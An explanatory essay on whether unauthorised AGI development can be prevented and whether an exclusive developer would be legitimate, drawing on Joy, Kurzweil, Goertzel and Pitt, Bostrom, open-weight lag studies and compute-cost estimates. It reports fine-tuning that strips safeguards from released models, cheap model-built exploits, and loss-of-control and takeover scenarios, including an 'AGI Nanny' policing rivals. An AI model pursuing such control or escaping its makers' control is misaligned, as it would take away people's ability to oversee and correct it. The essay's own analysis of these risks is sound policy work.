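# Whether independent AGI development can be prevented, and whether exclusive control of it would be legitimate

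## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful intellectual work that people do. Several large companies say they aim to build one. Some people who fear the results want governments to restrict who may try, and some would give a single authorised body the exclusive right. They worry about misuse, since a system that can do a virologist's or a hacker's work can do it for whoever runs it. They also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it.

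Opponents of rules against independent AGI development often make two arguments. The first, the impossibility argument, is that nobody can prevent such development, so the rules are futile. An independent developer is any person or group that builds AI without permission from whoever claims authority over its development. This includes hobbyists, criminal gangs, and well-funded laboratories in countries that never accepted the rules. The second argument is an objection to exclusive control, where one body may build AGI and can stop everyone else from doing so, by law or in practice. Critics hold that such a body would be dangerous whatever its intentions, and that it would have no right to its power.

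Together the arguments form a dilemma. If no one can stop independent developers, exclusive control is futile, because unauthorised developers will build AGI too. If someone can, whoever can stop them has a dangerous power over everybody else. On this reasoning, nobody should try to set up an exclusive developer.

The dilemma works only if both halves stay conditional. Someone who asserts flatly that prevention is impossible has no reason to fear a secure monopolist, though they may still fear a body that tries to become one and fails. The dilemma also leaves out partial prevention. A government might be able to stop nearly everyone but miss a hostile state or one very careful group. That could be the worst arrangement available, with enough power to oppress the public and too little to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, or it could be a tolerable one that buys time without total surveillance.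 Which it would be depends on facts about technology and institutions, not on the form of the argument. The conclusion counts against a single exclusive developer, but it does not justify letting everyone build AGI. Critics would need separate objections to several authorised developers, or to a ban enforced by states that build nothing themselves, although whoever enforced such a ban would also hold some of the power that the critics distrust.

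Two open letters brought related disagreements into public view in the summer of 2026. On July 24, as Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* recounts, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider adoption of AI models that institutions can download and modify. A second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed four days later, organised by employees of the leading AI companies. Its more than 1,300 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced development, warning that AI systems might soon automate AI research and advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Neither letter proposed a single developer, but the signatories were arguing about how widely AI should spread and whether anyone can or should hold it back, and both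 of the older arguments depend on those questions.

### AGI and superintelligence

Researchers disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use the term for a system that performs at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard, and measures AI systems against it with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this definition leaves unclear which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

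These differences would matter when drafting a rule, because developers have to be able to tell when they are about to break it. They also affect how one reads announcements. *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had described its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the beginning of the "AGI era". This is the company's account of its own product, and it could be true under a loose definition of AGI but false under a strict one. For example, a system that matched the median person at most tasks but failed badly at the others would not meet a definition that required it to do essentially all economically useful intellectual work.

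A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, which compares the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than they did, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

The objection to exclusive control also applies in less extreme cases. Genewein and colleagues note that people can copy a digital system exactly, memory included, so whoever has one AGI can have as many as their computers can run. A body with a million tireless engineers, analysts and programmers would be unusually powerful, even if none of them were a genius.

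People often discuss AGI as if it were inevitable, and it is easy to confuse that view with the impossibility argument. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes a global race that many actors regard as inevitable, and notes that definitions of AGI and superintelligence cannot establish that it is. Even if the race were bound to produce AGI, an authorised developer might win it after shutting out all the others, so the impossibility argument needs the further claim that nobody can do this.

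### Training, running and modifying a model

Today's leading AI systems are models made up of billions of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. The weights then store what the model has learned, and running the model means using them to compute an output from new input. People can also modify a trained model, most often by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on a smaller set of data, perhaps to add a skill or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

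All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, but training a leading model takes far more than a short round of fine-tuning. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One processor doing a hundred trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years for that, so developers use thousands of processors at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, while better methods have cut the compute needed for any given result by about two-thirds each year.

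"Building AGI" can therefore cover several different activities. A group might train a system from scratch, which currently requires a large data centre. It might modify someone else's model until it qualifies as AGI. Or it might obtain a finished AGI and run it, which is not strictly building but would worry a regulator just as much. Inspectors who monitored every large data centre could detect the training run but still miss a copy of the weights on a hard drive.

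Whether outsiders can modify and run a model depends largely on what its developer releases. With a closed model, users send requests to the company's servers, and the company can monitor or refuse those requests or cut users off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines it more exactly as a model whose developer provides the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it on any input.

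Journalists and companies often use the term "open source" loosely for such models. The best-known definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, requires that users be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that they receive the training code and either the training data or, where the law forbids releasing it, a full description. Most downloadable models come without these, so their users can operate and adapt the model but could not repeat the process that produced it. The release of weights therefore only partly supports the impossibility argument, since a group that has them can skip the most expensive step but does not learn from them how to take the next one.

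Release is also permanent. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close one that is already open. They count the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights, because it gives people outside a handful of powerful countries and laboratories a say in how AI develops. They also warn that malicious users can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the benefit and the risk as inseparable, and they seem to be, since a developer can no more withdraw a released model from a criminal than from a university in a poor country. For now, Tse and colleagues add, the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial compute and expertise.

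A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The frontier moves, whereas AGI is a fixed level of ability, and arguments about small developers go wrong when people confuse the two. A group that never catches the leaders may still reach AGI after they do. Whether the delay makes the group harmless depends on what the leaders and everyone else have done in the meantime.

In late 2026 a few American companies build the strongest AI models. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited score that combines many tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI and Meta were also ahead of the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Kimi's weights are public,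 and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it about three months behind the leading closed models in early December. The computing hardware is also concentrated in a few companies. Truthout names Nvidia as the leader in advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the leaders in the cloud services that rent them out. Nobody has exclusive control of AI development now, but few organizations could train a frontier model.

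### Four aims a rule can have

People who say that nobody can stop AGI development do not always explain what stopping it would involve. Lawmakers who write a rule against it might have any of four aims, and a rule that fails at one may do well at another.

People who want to prevent independent AGI development might aim to make AGI impossible to build without permission. This is the most demanding aim, and it fails if even one group anywhere builds AGI anyway.

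People who want to prevent independent AGI development might want to delay it. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something like this. A rule that delayed AGI for five years and then collapsed would achieve its purpose if somebody used that time to make the systems safer or to prepare for them.

Those who want to prevent independent AGI development might aim to deter most of the people who would otherwise try it. Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught and how much they would then lose. It should therefore have a strong effect on a company with staff, investors and property, but much less on a group convinced that AGI, once built, would put it beyond the reach of any court.

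Or they might want to punish those who go ahead. In ordinary criminal law, punishment can serve justice even when it prevents nothing. But punishment requires a state strong enough to impose it, and once someone has built AGI, there might not be one. The builder might have gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough to overpower everyone else, or might have lost control of the system altogether.

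Even if its factual claim is correct, the impossibility argument bears directly only on the aim of making AGI impossible to build. Laws against murder have not made murder impossible, but few people consider them futile. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that one unauthorised AGI might end a society, whereas one murder does not. If a single unauthorised AGI would be catastrophic, cutting the number of builders from a hundred to one gains little except time. If the harm grows with the number of builders, or shrinks as defences improve, a rule that some builders evade could still be well worth having. Much of the disagreement about futility is therefore about how much damage one unauthorised AGI would do.

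The aims also support one another. Suppose that a hundred groups try to build AGI and that an enforcer has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each, independently of the rest. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the threat of punishment persuades ninety of the groups not to try, the chance of stopping the remaining ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, even though the enforcer is no better at catching anyone and AGI is no harder to build. The numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent, since a method of evasion that worked for one group could spread to others. Still, an enforcer that cannot make independent AGI development impossible may be able to make it much less likely.

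### Power, authority and legitimacy

The objection to exclusive control also requires distinguishing power, authority and legitimacy. Power is the ability to make others do something, or to stop them, whether or not they agree. Authority is a recognised position from which a person or body gives instructions that others generally accept as binding. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, which is different from having the power to do so or producing good results. Philosophers disagree about what confers this right.

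A company that owned the only data centre large enough to train AGI would have power, and a ministry legally responsible for licensing data centres would have authority. Neither fact would settle whether the company or the ministry had legitimacy.

Critics of exclusive control make two separate charges. The first is that the controller would be dangerous, a claim about power that calls for evidence about how people behave when nobody can check them. The second is that the controller would have no right to its position. A scrupulous and competent monopolist whom nobody had chosen might be safe and still have no right to its position, while a body that every government had voted to create could be dangerous. Neither safeguards against abuse nor a vote would therefore fully answer the critics alone.

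Independent development also raises a question of legitimacy. Someone who builds AGI without asking permission may be imposing a serious risk on billions of people who had no say. Truthout objects that neither of the summer's letters addresses whether the public has any right to limit or refuse the technology, and a developer who answers to no authority ignores that question too.

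## The argument that AGI development cannot be prevented

People usually state the impossibility argument in a sentence or two, which makes its assumptions hard to see. A fuller version is roughly as follows.

1. Many people and groups want AGI, and some will pursue it whatever the law says.
2. The scientific knowledge they need is public, or soon will be.
3. The equipment they need keeps getting cheaper.
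4. No authority can watch everyone or enforce its rules in every country.
5. Therefore someone will build AGI without permission.

The conclusion does not strictly follow from the premises, because it also assumes that AGI is possible and that ambition, knowledge and affordable equipment are enough to produce it. Incomplete enforcement matters only if it misses a group that could build AGI. Governments cannot watch every garage, but hardly anyone working in one could train a frontier model. The argument therefore depends heavily on its premises about knowledge and cost, because an enforcer is more likely to overlook a capable group if there are many of them. Both premises describe trends, so they support a prediction about some future decade better than a claim about the present.

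### Joy and Kurzweil on relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted most of these premises but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within the reach of individuals and small groups. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. Knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies, without rare materials or large facilities. Joy wrote that "ideas can't be put back in a box", since anyone can copy them.

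Joy accepted something close to the premises about knowledge and cost, but he still called for relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He thought such a ban would be difficult but not impossible for inspectors to verify. The difficulty would grow with how hard it was to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and commercial and military uses overlap in these fields. He therefore expected that verification would require a system of unprecedented scale and scientists willing to blow the whistle, and that people who would lose privacy and trade secrets would strongly resist it.

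Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions about intelligent machines had first alarmed Joy, replied a few months later in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but opposed abandoning whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology had no central programme to shut down, because it came from a general trend towards smaller devices that a great many projects pursued for different reasons. He wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also argued that a broad ban would push the work underground, where it would continue without ethics or regulation and leave the least responsible people, such as terrorists, with a monopoly on deadly expertise.

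The claim about underground work needs more support than Kurzweil gave it. A developer in hiding escapes the regulator but also loses investors, customers, open recruitment and the use of large premises. How much this slows the work depends on how much money and equipment it takes. The claim also fits poorly with his economic argument, because companies pursue a technology largely to sell the results, which a hidden developer cannot do openly. The "economic suicide" argument also assumes that competitors carry on. If everyone observed a ban, nobody would fall behind, although each would have a reason to cheat. Even so, a ban that greatly reduced the amount of work might leave most of the remainder to less responsible developers.

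Kurzweil thought some rules could work, and he supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, and any machine that did copy itself would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. He said his remaining disagreement with Joy was about granularity, meaning how broad a field people can and should give up.

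### Goertzel and Pitt on bans and openness

A fine-grained rule must separate what it forbids from what it allows. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could draw that line for AGI. They had a stake because they were developing OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. Their argument depends on what they call an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is realistic in the short to medium term.

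Goertzel and Pitt argued that before that moment, governments would have no workable target. Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, already earns money in much of the economy, and no agreed test separates it from early progress towards AGI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts tried to devise such tests but reached no definitive result. Goertzel and Pitt asked how an official would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing a government-approved statistical formula with a better machine-learning program. They also expected that if one country slowed down, others would speed up to gain the economic advantage.

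After a Sputnik moment, the benefits of AGI would be so obvious that at least one country would pursue them. Engineers would work faster than diplomats could negotiate, and cheating would be hard to detect. Unlike a nuclear test, a secret AGI project might have no large physical effects that foreign governments could observe from a distance. Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception. If progress stalled after the Sputnik moment, governments might have time to build a treaty system like the one for nuclear weapons.

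This is a better argument against banning AI research in general than against a rule based on something measurable. Lawmakers who cannot define AGI could still restrict very large training runs, though the restriction would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. The claim about detection also depends on how the system is built. In 2012 OpenCog was mostly a single program that did not need many machines, and a foreign government is more likely to notice the thousands of processors that train a leading model today.

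Goertzel and Pitt concluded that governments are very unlikely to ban AGI. This is a forecast of what governments will choose, not of what they could do. Using it to advise all governments against a ban would be circular, because they would be rejecting a ban on the grounds that they will reject it. It gives a single government a stronger reason against a ban, because that government may be unable to change other countries' refusal.

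They added that a failed ban could be worse than none. If some states systematically violated it, development would move from cooperative developed countries to "rogue nations". They conceded that this would slow AGI down somewhat, but argued that it might also reduce the chance that the first AGI came from people who cared about ethics. They did not estimate the size of either effect. A ban that gained twenty years and made the pool of developers slightly worse would be much easier to defend than one that gained six months and left only the worst developers.

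Goertzel and Pitt thought open development was probably safer than closed, but said that their preference was intuitive and that neither approach was a panacea. Outsiders can find flaws in public code, and Goertzel and Pitt distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone. They also doubted that a closed project could keep its work to itself, because someone might subvert its leaders, an outside force might seize it, or a member might defect for power or money. If they are right, unauthorised developers could also get AGI by taking it from the authorised project. The argument that AGI development cannot be prevented would then depend much less on the premises that the knowledge is public and the equipment is cheap.

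However, one of their observations counts against the argument. Knowledge about many dangerous technologies is already public, yet the many terrorist groups that exist make little use of it. Public knowledge and a strong motive have therefore seldom been enough. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that people who join these groups seldom have the skill to turn published research into a working system, but they admitted that nobody can say how much protection this gives. The protection may also be temporary, since a capable AI assistant could supply some of the missing skill.

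In *Superintelligence*, a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) returned to the subject and replied directly to Joy. He wrote that many different actors around the world were developing advanced technologies for their own reasons, and that stopping everything was not feasible "short of imposing a global police state". He thought such a state would be very difficult to create, ethically dubious and probably ineffective. He also thought AGI would be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, which need special materials and expensive machinery and have few obvious commercial uses. Because he makes an exception for a police state, much of his argument gives a strong reason not to attempt prevention but does not show that it is impossible.

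Goertzel and Pitt had described an "AGI Nanny", an AGI of at least human intelligence with wide powers to watch and police the world, which would forcibly stop anyone from building more advanced AGI too early. They saw no reason in principle why this could not work, though they asked how such a system could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. If they were right, the premise about enforcement may be true of human police but not of whoever builds AGI first. Prevention would then be impossible only until AGI exists, and the order in which developers succeed would matter a great deal.

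### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a more general reason to doubt that anyone can hold a technology back for ever. His technological completion conjecture is that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease".

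According to this argument, neglecting a line of research only postpones its results. Work in other fields continues to improve instruments and general understanding. Eventually researchers reach the same capability by another route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. If this is true of AGI, better processors and a fuller understanding of the brain could put it within reach of a small team even if nobody had worked on it directly for decades.

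Bostrom did not claim to have proved the conjecture, and he described two ways it could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or there might be a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. A permanently successful ban on AGI would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming the point in dispute. The reasoning behind the conjecture still has some weight, because it suggests that enforcers would have to maintain the ban while AGI became steadily easier to develop.

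The conjecture applies only if research does not stop everywhere, and stopping all research would mean giving up far more than a ban on AGI would. Bostrom did not specify when a capability would arrive, who would obtain it, or whether they would use it. Funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability, and he thought the order in which technologies arrive could affect how things turn out. The conjecture would be fulfilled if an authorised laboratory built AGI in 2150 or if a hobbyist built it in 2030.

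### Four readings of the conclusion

The claim that "someone will build AGI without permission" has a weak and a strong reading, and much of the argument's apparent strength comes from people using evidence for the weak one to support the strong one.

The weakest reading of the claim that AGI development cannot be prevented is that someone will try to build AGI. This assumes only that many people want AGI, and it is hardly in doubt, since OpenCog's developers announced their attempt years ago. It is not an objection to a rule against AGI development, because legislators usually forbid things that some people want to do.

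A stronger reading is that some independent developer will eventually succeed. This requires all four premises to stay true until then. Falling costs support this reading, because a group that cannot afford AGI this decade may be able to afford it in the next. The completion conjecture would support it too, if we also assume that authorised developers cannot shut everyone else out once they have AGI of their own. If this reading is correct, no rule can make unauthorised AGI permanently impossible, though a rule could still postpone it or reduce the number of people who build it.

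Some people mean instead that an independent developer will succeed before any authorised one. None of the premises supports this, because they do not compare the two. Published research and cheaper processors help an authorised laboratory as much as an independent developer, and the laboratory can also recruit openly and build large data centres. An independent developer might still succeed first if the authorised one went slowly for safety, or if a hostile state committed its full resources to the attempt. Under a total ban there would be no authorised developer, so the first to succeed would be someone who had broken or escaped the ban. Goertzel and Pitt feared this situation. The ban could then do harm if the people it stopped would have built a safer system than the people it missed. A licensing system that let careful developers continue would not have this defect.

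The strongest reading of the claim is that no useful delay is possible. If so, permanent prevention is also impossible, since it would be a delay without end. This reading requires either that capable groups already have the knowledge and equipment and enforcement is too weak to slow them, or that some delay is possible but nobody could do anything worthwhile with it. Goertzel and Pitt seem to have thought delay possible, since they remark that even a widely violated ban would slow AGI somewhat. They worried that the extra time would be worth less than what was given up for it.

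Only this last reading would make rules futile for someone concerned with the arrival of the first unauthorised AGI. The usual evidence, that surveillance has gaps and some countries will not cooperate, mainly supports the reading about eventual success. Showing that the gaps are large enough to make delay useless requires separate evidence about present costs and the speed of progress.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

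Part of the argument's appeal is mathematical. An event that is unlikely on each occasion becomes likely if there are enough occasions. Suppose *n* groups try to build AGI and each independently has a probability *p* of succeeding. The chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The numbers in this example and those that follow are invented. If 100 groups each have a 2 per cent chance of developing AGI in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, although any particular group will almost certainly fail. Only 35 such groups are needed to make success more likely than not.

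The same formula can be used to estimate the effect of enforcement. If a rule cuts each group's chance of success to 0.2 per cent a year, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds in a given year falls to about 18 per cent. Over ten years on the same terms, the chance is about 86 per cent. The rule raises the average wait for the first success from a little over one year to about five and a half. This delay would make a large difference to someone who needed five years to prepare, though the rule would have almost no effect on whether AGI eventually arrives. Falling costs would shorten the wait by raising both the number of groups and each group's chance of success.

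The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that the groups' chances of success are independent. Suppose all 100 groups need the same scarce input, and enforcement has an 80 per cent chance of cutting off the supply to everyone. No group succeeds if the supply is cut off, and each has its original 2 per cent chance if it is not. The probability of at least one success in the year is then 0.2 × 0.87, or about 17 per cent. An enforcer who controls the input does not have to find the groups, or even know how many there are.

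Part of that fall occurs because each group's overall chance is lower, at 0.2 × 2 per cent, or 0.4 per cent. If the groups succeeded or failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 33 per cent. The rest of the fall, from 33 to 17 per cent, occurs because the groups now tend to fail together.

A mistaken idea shared by every group would have a similar effect without any enforcement. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that today's methods cannot produce AGI at all, and that otherwise they give each group a 4 per cent chance. Each group's overall chance is still 2 per cent, but the probability that at least one of the hundred succeeds falls from 87 per cent to about 49 per cent, because they all fail if the methods don't work.

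Whether these results favour the enforcer depends largely on whether control of the input lasts. If enforcement either works permanently or fails permanently, the chance that anyone ever succeeds is at most 20 per cent, however long the groups keep trying. But if enforcers must cut off the supply again each year, with the same 0.8 probability each time, the chance of at least one success within ten years is about 85 per cent. A single bottleneck can therefore defeat the argument from large numbers, but only while the input stays scarce and the enforcer controls it. For AGI, the obvious candidate is the compute needed for training, and the premise about falling costs is in effect a prediction that this bottleneck will disappear.

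## What a small group can build

Whether equipment is a bottleneck for independent developers depends on what they want to do. Running or slightly modifying a released model costs little. Copying some of a stronger model's behaviour costs more, but a small company can afford it. Training a model from scratch to compete with the leading laboratories takes thousands of specialised processors. Only a group that trained from scratch would have a model built without relying on a larger organisation's work.

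### Running and modifying a released model

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it. Each weight usually takes one or two bytes, and engineers can compress it to half a byte with some loss of quality. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, has 235 billion weights, so even a compressed copy needs almost 120 gigabytes. A gaming graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes at most. To run the model at a useful speed, a group would probably want several specialised AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A model with 32 billion weights, compressed the same way, needs only 16 gigabytes and fits on one good gaming card.

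Users often compress models themselves. Fast Company Middle East reports that users quickly shrank GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and re-released it in a version that runs locally without internet access. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that, as of August 2025, models small enough for consumer graphics cards were matching the performance of frontier models within a year.

A group with no hardware can pay a hosting company to run a model and be charged by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) priced a simulated cyberattack in which the model processed 100 million tokens, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

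These sums already buy some dangerous abilities. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. But these abilities fall short of AGI. In November, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two that lead its general ranking, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A small group could download AGI only after someone else had built it and either published the weights or had them stolen.

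Modifying a released model is also cheap and takes very little expertise, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, which reports thousands of versions on the sharing site Hugging Face from which users have stripped every safeguard. Such changes expose abilities the model already has or add a narrow one, which is far from turning a present-day model into AGI.

### How far released models trail the leaders

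If small groups depend on released models, it matters a great deal how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI measured this delay with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The delay averaged four months, up from three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

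Epoch AI used a lenient test for catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the delay to six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. At that time, however, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model scored 60.

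Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Leading laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because researchers testing Chinese models may have to use outside hosting companies that run them badly.

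Open models trail closed ones by a similar delay in hacking ability. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also tested models in simulated computer networks. In a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

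AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. More importantly, the comparison did not include the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October Epoch AI put the open-weight models' lag in hacking at six to seven months, so the narrowing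 that AISI saw may not have lasted.

Even the longer estimates leave little time to prepare. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI takeover is less of a concern, because if the closed models are safe and the open ones are not, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and help them plan. This requires the leading laboratories to control their own systems, which the essay says nobody yet knows how to ensure.

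The delay measures how soon a small group can run a model as good as today's best models. It is weak evidence of what the group could build, because small groups do not make the models they run. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models come from China, and lists models from Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Such companies are poor only compared with the leading developers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. The two Chinese companies could still train large models of their own.

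Individuals therefore depend on a few companies to keep releasing model weights, and those companies may stop. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay calling open-source AI "the path forward", but by April 2026 Meta was backing away from that policy. Alibaba showed signs of doing the same. If these companies stopped releasing weights, by choice or because of a law, small groups would keep the models they had already downloaded but would get no better ones.

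### Copying a stronger model's answers

A developer who cannot obtain a strong model's weights may still be able to buy its answers to a large number of questions and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies loosely call this distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with its Claude models.

Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, into a smaller model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. A student model with 32 billion weights would therefore need 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight specialised chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in under three days. A university department could manage this, provided that somebody else had already trained both R1 and the student model.

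A distilled model keeps much of the original's ability, but not all of it. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. The distilled version with 32 billion weights scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent. A version with 1.5 billion weights still scored 83.9 per cent in mathematics, but only 33.8 per cent in science, where guessing among the four options would score 25. Distillation evidently preserves some skills much better than others in a very small model. Epoch AI's essay expresses doubt that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

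In an essay, Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold but not tenfold. Developers who want strong reasoning usually also need large-scale training by trial and error, which distillation does not replace. Distilled models may also be worse at unfamiliar work than their scores on popular benchmarks suggest.

Distillation helps a group follow a more advanced developer, since the student model needs a stronger teacher model. A laboratory that built AGI could keep it for internal use or sell access only to customers it trusted, leaving outsiders with few answers to copy. Companies that sell to millions of people have a commercial reason not to restrict access in this way, but an authorised developer with no competitors would find it easier.

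### Training from nothing

The compute used to train existing models gives a rough idea of what independent development would cost. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. If a chip costs $30,000 and sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moonshot would have needed about 1,800 chips for three months, and buying them would have cost about $55 million. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the same assumptions, that would take about 21,000 chips costing about $630 million. Renting the chips would be cheaper than buying them, but buildings, electricity and staff would add to the bill.

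AI companies also use most of their compute for experiments rather than the final training run. This is true even of MiniMax and Z.ai, which can copy ideas that others have already tested. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving its customers, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

A group might try to avoid the cost of a data centre by pooling volunteers' computers over the internet. If 10,000 volunteers each contributed a machine that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, and none of that computation was wasted, they could match the training compute of Kimi K2.5 in 67 days and the estimated training compute of GPT-5 in about two years. That speed is optimistic for a home computer.

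In practice, much of the computing power would go to waste. Computers that train one model together have to keep exchanging their changes to the weights. Data centres use very fast cables for this, but over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, sending one byte for each of 235 billion weights would take more than five hours. Engineers can compress the updates and exchange them less often, but if they go too far, the participants' copies drift apart and the model learns less from each operation. Most home computers also could not hold a model of that size, so the participants would have to split it among them and communicate even more. Developers have trained working language models over the internet, but on a much smaller scale than the frontier laboratories.

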